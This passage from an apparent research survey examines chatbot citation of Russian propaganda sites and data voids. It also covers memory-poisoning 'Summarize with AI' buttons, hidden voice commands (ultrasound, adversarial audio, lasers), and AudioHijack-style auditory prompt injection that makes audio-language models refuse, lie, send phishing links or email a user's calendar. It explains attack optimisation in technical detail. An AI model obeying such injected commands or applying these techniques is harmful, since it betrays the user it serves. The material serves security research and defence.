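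Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate. On one day in April 2025, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times each from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 were responses to narrow prompts, either NewsGuard's own or ones modelled on obscure Pravda stories, and none were responses to the three prompts about widely debunked claims. The researchers concluded that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does.

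The difference in wording can't account for the whole gap. Even if all 21 false answers came from the ten narrow prompts, the rate for those prompts would be 21 of 320, or about 7%. The choice of chatbots probably mattered, since Gemini alone gave 14 of the 21. Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation. But according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, NewsGuard scored debunkings separately, at 48.2% of answers, with another 18.2% inconclusive. Outsiders can't settle the point without NewsGuard's full set of prompts and scoring rules. The academic study is also limited by repetition. Three of its four chatbots rarely varied their answers to the same prompt, so 416 answers to 13 prompts carry much less information than answers to 416 different prompts would.

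Later audits measured different things. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked about the war in Ukraine in five languages and counted citations of Russian state-attributed sources. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos tested claims from one sanctioned Russian outlet. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) deliberately chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites covered but mainstream media barely did. In *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies asked four assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election.

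| Audit | Size | What the auditors counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims, 10 chatbots | Repeating the false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 answers, 4 chatbots | Supporting the false claim | 5% |
| ISD | 4 chatbots, 5 languages | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | Almost 20% |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | 3,000 answers, 5 models | Supporting or amplifying the outlet's claims | About 17% |
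| GDI | 256 answers, 2 models | Repeating a false or contested claim, even with a warning | 70–71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 answers, 4 assistants | Citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% in Russian, 4.0% in Latvian |

Much of the difference between GDI's higher figure and the others comes from how the answers were scored. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral Large presented it as true in 48% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28%. Those are about 34% and 20% of all their answers, on questions chosen to be as difficult as possible. The results also depend partly on chance. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, some answers said yes, some gave the claim with a caveat or simply attributed it to Russia, and some said there was no evidence for it.

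### Voids, flooding and the Latvian election

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. That test seems too strict, because flooding should have the most effect where there is least competition. Grooming and data voids would therefore both lead to citations on obscure subjects. The paper's better argument is that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whereas someone exploiting data voids would concentrate on subjects that others neglect. Both explanations can also be true of the same page, since a data void explains why an assistant retrieved it and grooming is a theory of why somebody published it.

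Their data also weaken the case for blaming Pravda. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so at least 17 of the 21 false answers had some other basis. The chatbots may have found the same story elsewhere, learned it in training or accepted the premise of the question.

In September 2026, Jānis Sārts, who directs the NATO-accredited centre in Riga that conducted the Latvian study, said that deliberate poisoning of language models was the most likely explanation for its early results. According to bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается* (2026), his team had tested more than 50 questions and had not found the same pattern in another country. In the full report in November, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues instead mainly blame the way assistants choose sources, a problem made worse in Latvia by Russia's long-standing presence in Russian-language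 media. They found that Russian-language answers about Sweden's election also cited hostile-state sources often, in 20.9% of cases, and that the rate in Latvia did not rise as the vote approached.

Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports that only 44 of 4,531 citations of hostile-state sources were to the Pravda network. The rest were mostly to openly Russian institutions and media, such as the Foreign Ministry and Sputnik. The AI assistants' answers were generally factual, so a citation here doesn't mean the assistant repeated a falsehood.

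These results don't fit the data-void explanation neatly either, because hostile-state sources appeared most often, in 54.3% of answers, on the well-documented topics of history, language and minorities. A topic with plenty of coverage in Latvian may have much less independent coverage in Russian, which would make it a data void only in Russian, but the published figures don't establish this. Wording also had an effect. When the question was about discrimination against Russian speakers, 80% of answers cited a hostile-state source, compared with 56.7% when it was a neutral question about minority-language rights.

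### Citing a page and training on it

All these audits tested what chatbots wrote, and most of the citations came from live searches. Sadeghi and Blachez write that Pravda infiltrates the "retrieved data" of chatbots, but the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* cites the same audit for the claim that Pravda's content enters the training data. A link in an answer is evidence that a search found the page, but not that the page changed the model's parameters.

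Researchers need other evidence to show that a model was trained on a page. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) first searched Common Crawl, which held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The researchers then gave the opening sentence of a known article to Llama 3.1 405B, a base model without web search, to see whether the model would reproduce the rest.

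They couldn't test Pravda this way, because most of its articles are newer than the model's training data, which ends in December 2023. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from a site in another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although nearly 10,000 of the site's pages had been archived. Either Meta's filters removed those pages or the model trained on them without memorising them.

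Pravda's 40,000 pages are at most 0.002% of the roughly two billion in a single monthly crawl. That may still be enough to matter, since the vaccine experiment by Alber and colleagues found a measurable effect when 0.001% of the training tokens were false. But the false articles in that experiment all reached the training data and concerned one subject, while Pravda's pages cover many subjects and must first pass curation. DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model, but this is the wrong comparison because those documents planted a backdoor rather than a false claim.

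Confusing citation with grooming also inflates estimates of exposure. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give people in the European Union at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine a month. It multiplies rough figures for chatbot use by the 18% of ISD's answers that cited Russian state-attributed sources. Some of ISD's questions were deliberately biased, and an answer that cites a Russian ministry to contradict it would still count.

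### Manipulating recommendations

Businesses have a more obvious reason than governments to plant pages. Germain describes a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. He also found assistants relying on a fake study of a medical product and on sponsored financial content. These pages exploit a mild void. Plenty has been written about accounting software, for example, but perhaps little that directly ranks it, apart from what sellers publish.

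Microsoft (2026) describes another method, which it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary, but also to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that to its memory, it may favour the company in later conversations. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in industries including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Ready-made tools make such a button easy to add.

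This is prompt injection, because the visitor unknowingly submits somebody else's instruction. The saved memory then becomes a poisoned source that the assistant consults later. Unlike a planted web page, this attack affects only people who click, but it could influence the answers they get even on well-covered subjects. Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many succeeded. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that researchers could no longer reproduce some behaviours people had reported in its own Copilot.

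### When optimisation becomes poisoning

Defining poisoning as placing data to change a model's outputs is too broad, because it would include a hotel that rewrites its opening hours so that chatbots can read them. The American Sunlight Project separates grooming from ordinary search optimisation by its "malign intent", but outsiders rarely know a publisher's intent, and a company that exaggerates its merits may not consider its intent malign. It helps to consider purpose, falsity and concealment separately.

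| Case | Meant to change AI answers? | False? | Hides its origin or purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate opening hours in a machine-readable form | Yes | No | No |
| Labelled advertisement for human readers | No | Sometimes | No |
| Satire for human readers | No | Yes | No |
| State broadcaster's article for its own audience | No | Sometimes | No |
| Seller's ranking that poses as an independent review | Often | Sometimes | Yes |
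| "Summarize with AI" button with a hidden instruction | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Germain's hot dog page | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The most workable rule seems to be that poisoning requires an intention to change what AI systems produce and some deception, either in the content or about who is behind it and why. The content need not be false, since the hidden instruction in a button may contain no factual claim. Falsity isn't enough either, so a propagandist who sincerely writes a false article for human readers is not a poisoner, but someone who copies it onto a hundred disguised sites for chatbots to find is. Whether Pravda qualifies depends on its purpose, which researchers have inferred but not proved.

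The Reddit posts falsely claiming that Donald Trump had died of rabies are a difficult case because human readers were unlikely to believe them, but the group wrote them to mislead AI systems.

### Source ranking, citations and abstention

Companies that run AI assistants have some control over the problem, because how an assistant selects sources makes a large difference. Defence24 reports that on the same Russian-language questions about Latvia, 57.5% of answers from Google's Gemini cited a hostile-state source, compared with 20% for Google's AI Overviews and 16.8% for OpenAI's search.

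Blocking known sites is the simplest control, but it may not change the answers. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. Yet about the same number of answers agreed with the false or contested claim in both conditions (10 and 13). The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, but one likely reason is that the claims had spread to other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) identified 1,907 links to Pravda sites on Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, and no operator would block Wikipedia. In Latvia, blocking Pravda would have removed only 1% of the hostile-state citations.

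Displayed citations let a careful reader check where a claim came from, but they help less if the answer doesn't explain what the source is. In the Latvian and Swedish study, 773 answers drew on selected Russian state media, but only 42 named the outlet in the text. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 answers cited Pravda without supporting the false claim, but only one identified the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third treated it as one side of "conflicting reports". Claude sometimes searched without showing citations, so GDI's researchers had to work out its sources from the wording. Links can also do some harm. Chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to sanctioned or pro-Kremlin sites in the last quarter of 2025, according to 24tv.ua's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*.

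An assistant can also decline to answer when its sources are too few or too weak. Claude came close to this in one answer about Volnoye, when it attributed the claim to Russia's Defence Ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media. That answer gave the reader more information than a link alone or a refusal would. Alyukov and colleagues suggest passing on the warnings that search engines already show for some data voids, though search engines apply these inconsistently. Nobody seems to have measured how many false answers such warnings or refusals would prevent. They would also cast doubt on or withhold some correct answers, because a small company's new address or a village council's decision may have only one source on the web, and that source is usually right.

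## Ways of hiding a command in sound

An attacker who plants a command in sound usually has people within earshot and doesn't want them to notice it. Most methods for hiding the command date from 2016 to 2020, when the targets were voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. These assistants waited for a wake phrase, used a speech recogniser to turn the speech that followed into text, and carried out the command.

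### Hidden from whom

The command always has to reach the machine, so "hidden" describes what a person notices. There are four kinds of concealment.

| Kind of concealment | What a person nearby hears |
|---|---|
| Outside human hearing | Nothing, because the frequencies are too high |
| Audible but unintelligible | A noise that doesn't seem to contain words |
| Masked | Ordinary speech or music that covers the added signal |
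| Delivered without sound | Nothing, because the signal is light or a magnetic field |

Someone who can't hear the command may still see the phone light up or hear it answer. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker can reduce the risk of being noticed by first telling the device to dim its screen and lower its volume. The command may also leave a record. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) attacked speakers without screens and confirmed their results by reading the transcripts in the account's command log, which an owner could also read.

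### Ultrasound

People can't hear frequencies above about 20,000 hertz (cycles per second). A phone's microphone picks up some ultrasound anyway, and a filter behind it removes everything above the audible range. The attack works because the microphone and its amplifier distort the signal before it gets to the filter. An ideal microphone's output would be proportional to its input *s*. A real one adds a small squared term:

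output = A*s* + B*s*²

Suppose the input is two tones, at 25,000 and 25,400 hertz. Squaring their sum multiplies the tones together, and a standard identity gives the result:

2 cos(*a*) cos(*b*) = cos(*a* − *b*) + cos(*a* + *b*)

The product is therefore a tone at the difference, 400 hertz, and another at the sum, 50,400 hertz. The filter removes the higher one, along with the original tones and the other ultrasonic products. The 400-hertz tone is well within the range of speech, so it passes through. Nobody in the room could have heard it, because it forms inside the device.

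Speech is a mixture of many tones. To send it, the attacker makes the strength of an ultrasonic tone rise and fall with the speech wave *v*. After the squaring and filtering, the device is left with

(B/2)(1 + 2*v* + *v*²)

The 2*v* is the spoken command, and the *v*² is a distortion that some defences look for.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on 16 models of device, including iPhones, an Amazon Echo and an Audi car, and succeeded on nearly all of them. They counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised every word correctly. The greatest distance was 175 centimetres, for an iPhone 4s. An iPhone 6 Plus woke up only at 2 centimetres and never recognised the command that followed. Both phones ran Siri, so the microphone hardware evidently mattered more than the recogniser. Background noise also mattered. An Apple Watch carried out "turn on airplane mode" every time in simulated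 office noise, but only 30% of the time in simulated street noise.

The researchers reasonably called the commands inaudible because the signal was above 20,000 hertz. But when they used a phone to transmit at the lowest frequencies they tried, some of the signal leaked below that limit and sounded like crickets.

In the same year, Song and Mittal (2017), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, reported 100% success against an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% against an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. An attacker can't extend the range just by turning up the volume, because an ultrasonic speaker distorts sound in the same way as a microphone and, when loud, starts to produce an audible version of the command. Spreading the signal across many speakers reduces the problem, and *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) describes an array that reached Alexa and Google's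 assistant from up to 7.6 metres.

### Noise that a recogniser turns into words

An attacker with an ordinary loudspeaker can instead produce a sound that people hear but don't understand. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) showed how to do this. The recognisers of the time cut speech into slices of about 20 milliseconds and reduced each slice to a few numbers describing its dominant frequencies, which discarded detail that people use to make out words. The researchers extracted those numbers from a spoken command and used them, with added noise, to build a new sound that kept most of the information the recogniser needed but lost much of that detail.

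They played the results from about three metres away to an iPhone 6 and a Samsung Galaxy S4, both running Google's speech recogniser. The background noise was 15 decibels quieter than the commands. Paid online workers, who could replay the clips, typed what they thought they heard.

| Command | Phones correct: normal → altered | People correct: normal → altered |
|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% → 95% | 89% → 22% |
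| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% → 45% | 69% → 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% → 40% | 87% → 94% |

People understood the altered version of the last command better than the phones did, so it failed completely as a hidden command. The researchers had judged that clip unintelligible before the test. They suggest that Americans may know the phrase too well to miss it. People can also make the opposite mistake and judge a clip too easy to understand, because unintelligible audio becomes clear once the listener knows the words. For this reason, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) withheld the text of one clip from the reviewers of *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*. Even a good listening test is therefore weak evidence of whether an owner would understand the clip when hearing it again after seeing what the phone did.

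Carlini and colleagues made much less intelligible commands for CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser whose parameters they knew. Sphinx was less sensitive than people to how long each speech sound lasted, so the researchers made the sounds far shorter than in normal speech. Only one of 377 attempts to transcribe these commands captured the meaning. In another test, they put a clip between two spoken sentences, and only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it. The rest apparently took it for noise. The noise was still audible, though, and might make a device's owner suspicious.

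These clips worked when the researchers fed the files directly into Sphinx, but failed when they played them through a loudspeaker. One reason was that the files contained sharp spikes that no speaker can reproduce. The researchers eventually succeeded by repeatedly playing and recording the sound while they were still computing it, each time correcting for the difference between the recording and the original. The correction was specific to the loudspeaker they used. One command took 32 hours to make. Sphinx recognised it in 82 of 100 attempts, from half a metre away in a room with almost no background noise.

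The clips for Google's recogniser had worked across a room, but two journalists had only "limited success" when they played the YouTube versions from laptops to their phones, according to Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017). "OK, Google" worked better than the other commands. One phone turned a request for the current location into "Frank Ocean". The compressed audio and the laptop speakers probably contributed to the poor results.

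### A command underneath speech or music

An adversarial perturbation allows an attacker to start with a normal recording and add something quiet. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, did this to DeepSpeech, a recogniser from Mozilla. Let *x* be the original recording, δ the added sound and *t* the transcript the attacker wants. They looked for the δ that minimises

|δ|² + *c* · error(*x* + δ, *t*)

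The first term penalises loudness, and the second is large when the recogniser is far from producing *t*. The constant *c* sets the balance between them. The calculation resembles training, except that it adjusts the recording instead of the model's parameters. The researchers also capped the loudness of δ, lowering the cap after each success until they could find no quieter solution.

In "Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" (2018), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner took 100 recordings of speech, chose ten wrong transcripts for each, and altered the audio so that DeepSpeech produced the exact wording every time. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe music as speech, which took a louder perturbation, or speech as silence, which took a quieter one. The attack was white-box, and they gave the files directly to the recogniser. None of the perturbations survived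 being played aloud and recorded again.

Papers on these attacks usually give the size of the perturbation in decibels. The signal-to-noise ratio is

10 log₁₀(power of the recording / power of the perturbation)

A perturbation 30 decibels below the recording has a thousandth of the recording's power, because 10 log₁₀(1,000) = 30. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the perturbation's amplitude is 1/√1,000, or about 1/32, of the recording's. Each further 10 decibels of difference divides the perturbation's power by ten.

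Carlini and Wagner's average of −31 decibels is a different measure. It compares the highest peak of the perturbation with the highest peak of the recording, and means that the first is about 1/35 of the second. A recording with one loud word and long pauses has a high peak, so it would get a good score even if the perturbation was easy to hear in the pauses. The researchers compare 31 decibels to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room, which most people can hear when the talking stops.

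### Masking

A better way to hide the perturbation is to put it where the ear is least sensitive. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. MP3 files are small partly because the encoder uses a model of hearing to discard masked sounds. An attacker can use the same model to decide where to add sound.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used it against Kaldi, a widely used open-source recogniser. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used it against Google's Lingvo. Instead of penalising all loudness, Qin and colleagues penalised only the part of the perturbation above the masking threshold. At each moment and frequency, the penalty is

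max(level of the perturbation − masking threshold, 0)

If the recording masks sounds below 40 decibels at some frequency, a perturbation of 35 decibels there incurs no penalty, and one of 45 decibels incurs a penalty of 5. The perturbation can therefore be fairly loud in total, as long as its loud parts coincide with louder parts of the recording.

Qin and colleagues altered 1,000 recordings, and the speech recogniser Lingvo transcribed the attacker's sentence perfectly from every one. It transcribed only 58.6% of the original recordings without error. Schönherr and colleagues succeeded in up to 98% of cases and found it easier to hide commands in music than in speech. Both teams knew the parameters of the recogniser they attacked.

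### What "imperceptible" measured

A distortion score is calculated from two audio files and can't establish what people hear. Schönherr and colleagues say that the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't measure perceptible noise, and their results illustrate this. The ratio was 19.4 decibels at their strictest masking setting and 21.8 at a looser one, so the strict version contained more added noise. Listeners still gave it a slightly higher average rating, though the difference could have been due to chance.

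Listening tests can also measure different things. In one of Schönherr and colleagues' tests, 22 people typed what they heard. They got 12.59% of the words wrong in the original recordings and 12.61% in the altered ones, and nobody made out the hidden command. This shows that the command was unintelligible and the original speech was still clear, but not that the added noise was inaudible. When another group compared each altered recording with the original, they usually rated the original higher.

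Qin and colleagues tested audibility directly by having listeners compare the masked attack with Carlini and Wagner's 2018 method. The listeners wore headphones and could replay the clips.

| Test | No perturbation | Masked perturbation | Carlini and Wagner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clip: does it contain any noise? | 19% yes | 23% yes | 66% yes |
| Two clips: are they identical? | 85% yes | 76% yes | 24% yes |
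| Two clips: which is the more natural? | 50% (guessing) | 66% chose the original | 82% chose the original |

Carlini and Wagner had described their perturbations as nearly inaudible, but listeners reported noise in two thirds of their answers in the first test. The masked perturbations passed that test, since the difference between 23% and 19% could easily be chance, but failed the third, where listeners had the original for comparison. The first test is closest to a real attack, because a victim normally has no clean copy. The masked attack can fairly be called "imperceptible" to such a victim, but only if the file goes straight into the recogniser.

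### What a room does to a perturbation

Walls and furniture reflect sound, so a microphone receives many overlapping, delayed copies of it. These copies are likely to disrupt a perturbation that depends on fine detail. When Qin and colleagues simulated rooms of different shapes and sizes, both the masked attack and Carlini and Wagner's method failed every time.

The researchers then computed perturbations designed to work across many simulated rooms. These succeeded in about 63% of cases in new simulated rooms, but every listener heard noise in them. Adding masking reduced success to about 50%, and 83% of listeners still heard noise, compared with 6% for clean recordings. (The figure for clean recordings was 19% in the earlier test. The researchers think clean audio seems cleaner to people who have just heard obviously noisy clips.) The attack was tested only in simulated rooms, and the researchers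 say it doesn't yet fully work in a real one.

An earlier attack that hid commands in songs worked through the air. Qin and colleagues note that it altered the music significantly, and Schönherr and colleagues add that the attacker had to adjust it for the particular speaker and recording device. Attacks at that time could either escape listeners' notice or work across a room, but nobody had convincingly shown one that did both.

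### Light instead of sound

Sugawara and colleagues used a laser instead of sound to send spoken commands to devices. The small microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to light as well as sound. Light that enters the microphone's opening produces small currents in its chip, which the circuit processes as sound, and it also seems to make the microphone's membrane vibrate. If the laser's brightness varies with the sound wave of a spoken command, the device receives that command.

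"Light Commands" reports laser attacks on 17 voice-controlled products. An attack counted as successful only if the device recognised four different commands, each three times in a row, so the results are given as the distance at which an attack met this standard, not as a success rate. A laser no more powerful than a legal laser pointer controlled a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor. Phones were harder to attack. Even with 12 times the power, the range was 10 metres for an iPhone XR and 5 metres for a Galaxy S9 and a Pixel 2. The phones also checked the speaker's voice, and the researchers had set them up to accept the voice in the recordings.

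A listening test would be pointless here because the beam makes no sound. The attack works only if the beam hits the microphone's opening. The beam can pass through a closed window but not a wall. Somebody might notice a bright spot on the speaker, although an infrared beam would not leave a visible one. Other researchers have delivered commands with magnetic fields, but *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the range of those attacks as less than 6 centimetres.

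### Which routes still work

The best recent evidence is for ultrasound. Ning, He and colleagues (2025) tested an ultrasound attack on 12 devices, including an iPhone 14 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot, in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*. Earlier long-range systems needed 40 or 61 speakers and bulky equipment. The new system fitted in a travel bag and used 12 small speakers with a 3D-printed structure that concentrates the ultrasound and blocks audible leakage. It sent a false text message with an average success rate of 76% at 8.85 metres.

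In a listening test, 42 volunteers aged 8 to 30 stood at different distances from the equipment in a very quiet room and reported whether they heard anything. A few heard faint or indistinct sounds within half a metre, and nobody heard anything from further away. The age range strengthens the test because children hear high frequencies best.

The attack's range fell only to 7.6 metres when someone walked back and forth across the beam. With the phone in the pocket of a person walking briskly, the attack still worked at least half the time at an average distance of 4.1 metres. Walls, windows and curtains weakened it too much for it to work reliably against a device in a closed room.

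Liu and colleagues sent ultrasound through a table instead of the air. The attacker hides a transmitter under the tabletop and needs about five seconds of the victim's voice to imitate it. Across six phones, including a Galaxy S24 and a Huawei Mate X6, the median success rate was at least 89.8% for waking the assistant and at least 82.8% for full commands. The maximum distance at which the attack worked at least half the time was between 113 and 158 centimetres, depending on the table's material. Objects on the table made little difference, although they block ultrasound sent through the air.

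Neither study tested a phone released after 2024, but their results suggest that manufacturers had not fixed the problem by then. The weakness is in the microphone, so replacing the software wouldn't remove it. An audio-language model using the same microphone would presumably receive the same commands, although both studies tested only conventional voice assistants.

The evidence for light is older. The devices Sugawara and colleagues tested were all on sale by 2019, and microphones differ enough that the distances at which the attack worked can't be assumed to hold for current products. The old noise clips and perturbations are even less likely to work now, because researchers made them for particular recognisers that newer models have largely replaced. However, the underlying calculation needs only a model whose parameters the attacker knows, and researchers have since used it on audio-language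 models.

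## Hidden commands against audio-language models

Siri and Alexa could carry out only the commands their makers had programmed, so an attacker who got words into the transcript had few actions to choose from. An audio-language model takes open-ended requests about any sound, and some models can also search the web, download files or send email. The calculation once used to make a recogniser produce a chosen transcript can make one of these models begin its answer with chosen words, and the model then tends to continue in line with them. The attacker therefore no longer has to hide a spoken command in the sound.

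### From sound wave to language model

In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) say developers still widely use the older design, which passes a transcript to a language model, because its parts are interchangeable and work with existing text models. The transcript leaves out tone, accent and background noise, so an attacker can reach the language model only by changing the transcribed words, which an operator can read.

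In an audio-language model, an encoder trained on sound turns each short slice of a recording into a list of numbers, and designs differ in how they use those numbers.

| Design | What the language model receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate transcriber | Text | Whisper followed by any text model |
| Discrete tokens | Codes from a fixed list | GLM-4-Voice |
| Continuous features | The encoder's numbers, converted to the form the model uses for text | Voxtral |
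| Hybrid | Codes and features together | Kimi-Audio |

A discrete-token model compares each slice of audio with a fixed list of reference sounds, called a codebook, and passes the code of the nearest one to the language model, which can treat the codes as extra vocabulary. Like rounding, this makes the sound compact but loses detail that continuous features keep. Of the 13 models that Chen and colleagues attacked, nine used continuous features, three used discrete tokens and one used both.

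### When material becomes a request

The sentence "send the minutes to Anna" is a request when a user says it in a voice chat, but part of the content to report when it occurs in a meeting that the user wants summarised. A developer can't remove this ambiguity by training the model to ignore all instructions in audio, because the model would then ignore users' spoken requests too.

Obeying a hidden command can do more harm when the model has tools. A tool call is text in an agreed format, which other software recognises and carries out, so whoever controls what the model writes can control what the software does. In one test, Chen and colleagues made models read the user's calendar and email its contents to an outsider. Without tools, the models could only have misled the user, who would have had a chance to doubt the answer.

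Most earlier attacks on these models were jailbreaks, including eight of the nine that Chen and colleagues compare with their own. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* that a jailbreak's wider harm is debatable, because the attacker is also the user and is usually the only person who sees the output. An auditory prompt injection instead harms a user who has done nothing wrong. The attacker's recording might be a clip the user uploads, a participant's audio in an online meeting, or a voice message that an agent opens automatically.

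### The 2023 demonstration

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, were the first to show that sound can carry hidden commands to a language model. They altered an audio clip so that PandaGPT, an open model that accepts images and sounds, replied with a phishing message when the user asked it to describe the clip. In a second attack, altered audio made the model say in its first reply that it would follow a certain instruction. That reply stayed in the conversation history, so the model kept following the instruction in later replies.

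Neither of the two more obvious methods had worked. Mixing a spoken command into the clip did nothing, because PandaGPT didn't act on speech. The researchers also tried to give the sound the same internal representation as a written command, but the model's encoders for sound and text had been trained separately and produced representations too different to match.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues presented a proof of concept. They gave examples rather than success rates, knew the model's parameters and put no limit on how much they changed the sound. In the second attack, the user could read the injected instruction in the model's first reply. But the work showed that cutting a model off from the internet doesn't protect it, since the user may give it the attacker's file.

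### How AudioHijack works

Chen and colleagues kept the idea of controlling the model's reply and removed most of these limitations. Their method, AudioHijack, starts with an ordinary recording and repeatedly adjusts it to minimise

average over *c* of L(M(*x*′, *c*), *r*) + α·D(*x*′) + β·S(*x*′)

Here *x*′ is the altered recording, *c* is a request the user might make, and M(*x*′, *c*) is the model's response to both. L is large when that response is far from *r*, the response the attacker wants. D grows as the recording departs from a natural sound, and S grows if the model's attention to the recording is too low. The constants α and β set the balance between L, D and S.

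The response *r* might be a refusal, a false claim or a tool call. No one speaks the command in the recording, even faintly, so even a listener with perfect hearing couldn't make it out. It first appears as words in the model's answer.

Rounding is an obstacle to this calculation. Suppose a codebook has entries at 1, 2 and 3, and a slice of sound has the value 1.8, which the model rounds to 2. If the attacker nudges the slice to 1.9, the model still rounds it to 2, so the calculation doesn't show which direction is better. To work out the direction, AudioHijack replaces the rounding with a weighted mixture of the entries, in which nearer ones count for more. The mixture changes a little between 1.8 and 1.9, which is enough to show the direction. AudioHijack still uses normal rounding to compute the model's response.

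The attacker also doesn't know what the user will ask. In failed attacks, the model's attention went mostly to the user's request instead of the recording. The term S counteracts this, and averaging over many sample requests helps even more. On Voxtral-Mini, a small model from Mistral AI, recordings prepared for a single pair of requests succeeded 18–65% of the time with other requests, while those prepared for many requests succeeded at least 77% of the time, even without S.

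Finally, the user may listen to the recording, and an added perturbation tends to sound like electronic noise. AudioHijack instead smears each short stretch of the recording slightly in time, as reflections from the walls of a room do, and D keeps the result close to a natural echo.

Chen and colleagues call the result imperceptible, but they didn't test it on listeners. They calculated signal-to-noise ratios of about 29 to 30 decibels for AudioHijack, compared with 22 to 27 for a standard added perturbation. However, they measured AudioHijack's changes against a copy of the recording that already had an echo, so the ratio leaves out the echo. Someone with the original might well notice that the altered version sounds more distant. A victim who has only the altered version would probably take it for an ordinary recording made in a room, but that is a guess.

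### How often it worked

The researchers tried to induce six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to hear nothing, refusing the user's request, giving false information, passing on a phishing link, adopting a persona and misusing a tool. Average success rates were 84–94% for the first five kinds, which were tested on all 13 models, and 79–96% for tool misuse, which was tested only on the three models that could use tools.

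The 13,000 trials for those five kinds used 130 altered recordings, one for each combination of model and target response, each tried with 100 new requests. The results are therefore strong evidence that an attacker doesn't need to know the request, but they give less information about how much success varies from one recording to another.

SpeechGPT was much harder to attack, with success rates of 15–42%. It has only 1,000 audio tokens, while the other discrete-token models have more than 16,300. Chen and colleagues think that rounding audio to so few tokens leaves the attacker too few possible changes. Using this as a defence would have a serious drawback, since the rounding also discards detail that the model could use to understand sound.

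The attack that read the calendar and then sent an email worked 59% of the time on Voxtral-Mini, compared with 83% and 95% on the other two models. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email.

Most of the altered recordings were 15 seconds long. To test longer ones, the researchers altered 15 seconds of clips lasting between one and ten minutes, and tried to make Gemma-3n, a small Google model, claim it heard nothing. Success fell from 97% in the one-minute clip to 58% in the ten-minute clip, where the altered part was 2.5% of the sound. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised success to 89%. The test covered one model and one easy misbehaviour, so it doesn't show how well a tool attack would work in an hour-long meeting. Computing time is unlikely to stop an attacker, because preparing the ten-minute clip took under two hours on two graphics processors.

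### From open models to commercial services

The recordings that Chen and colleagues prepared on public models also worked on related commercial services, but success rates varied widely.

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Giving false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
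| Passing on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopting a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misusing a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

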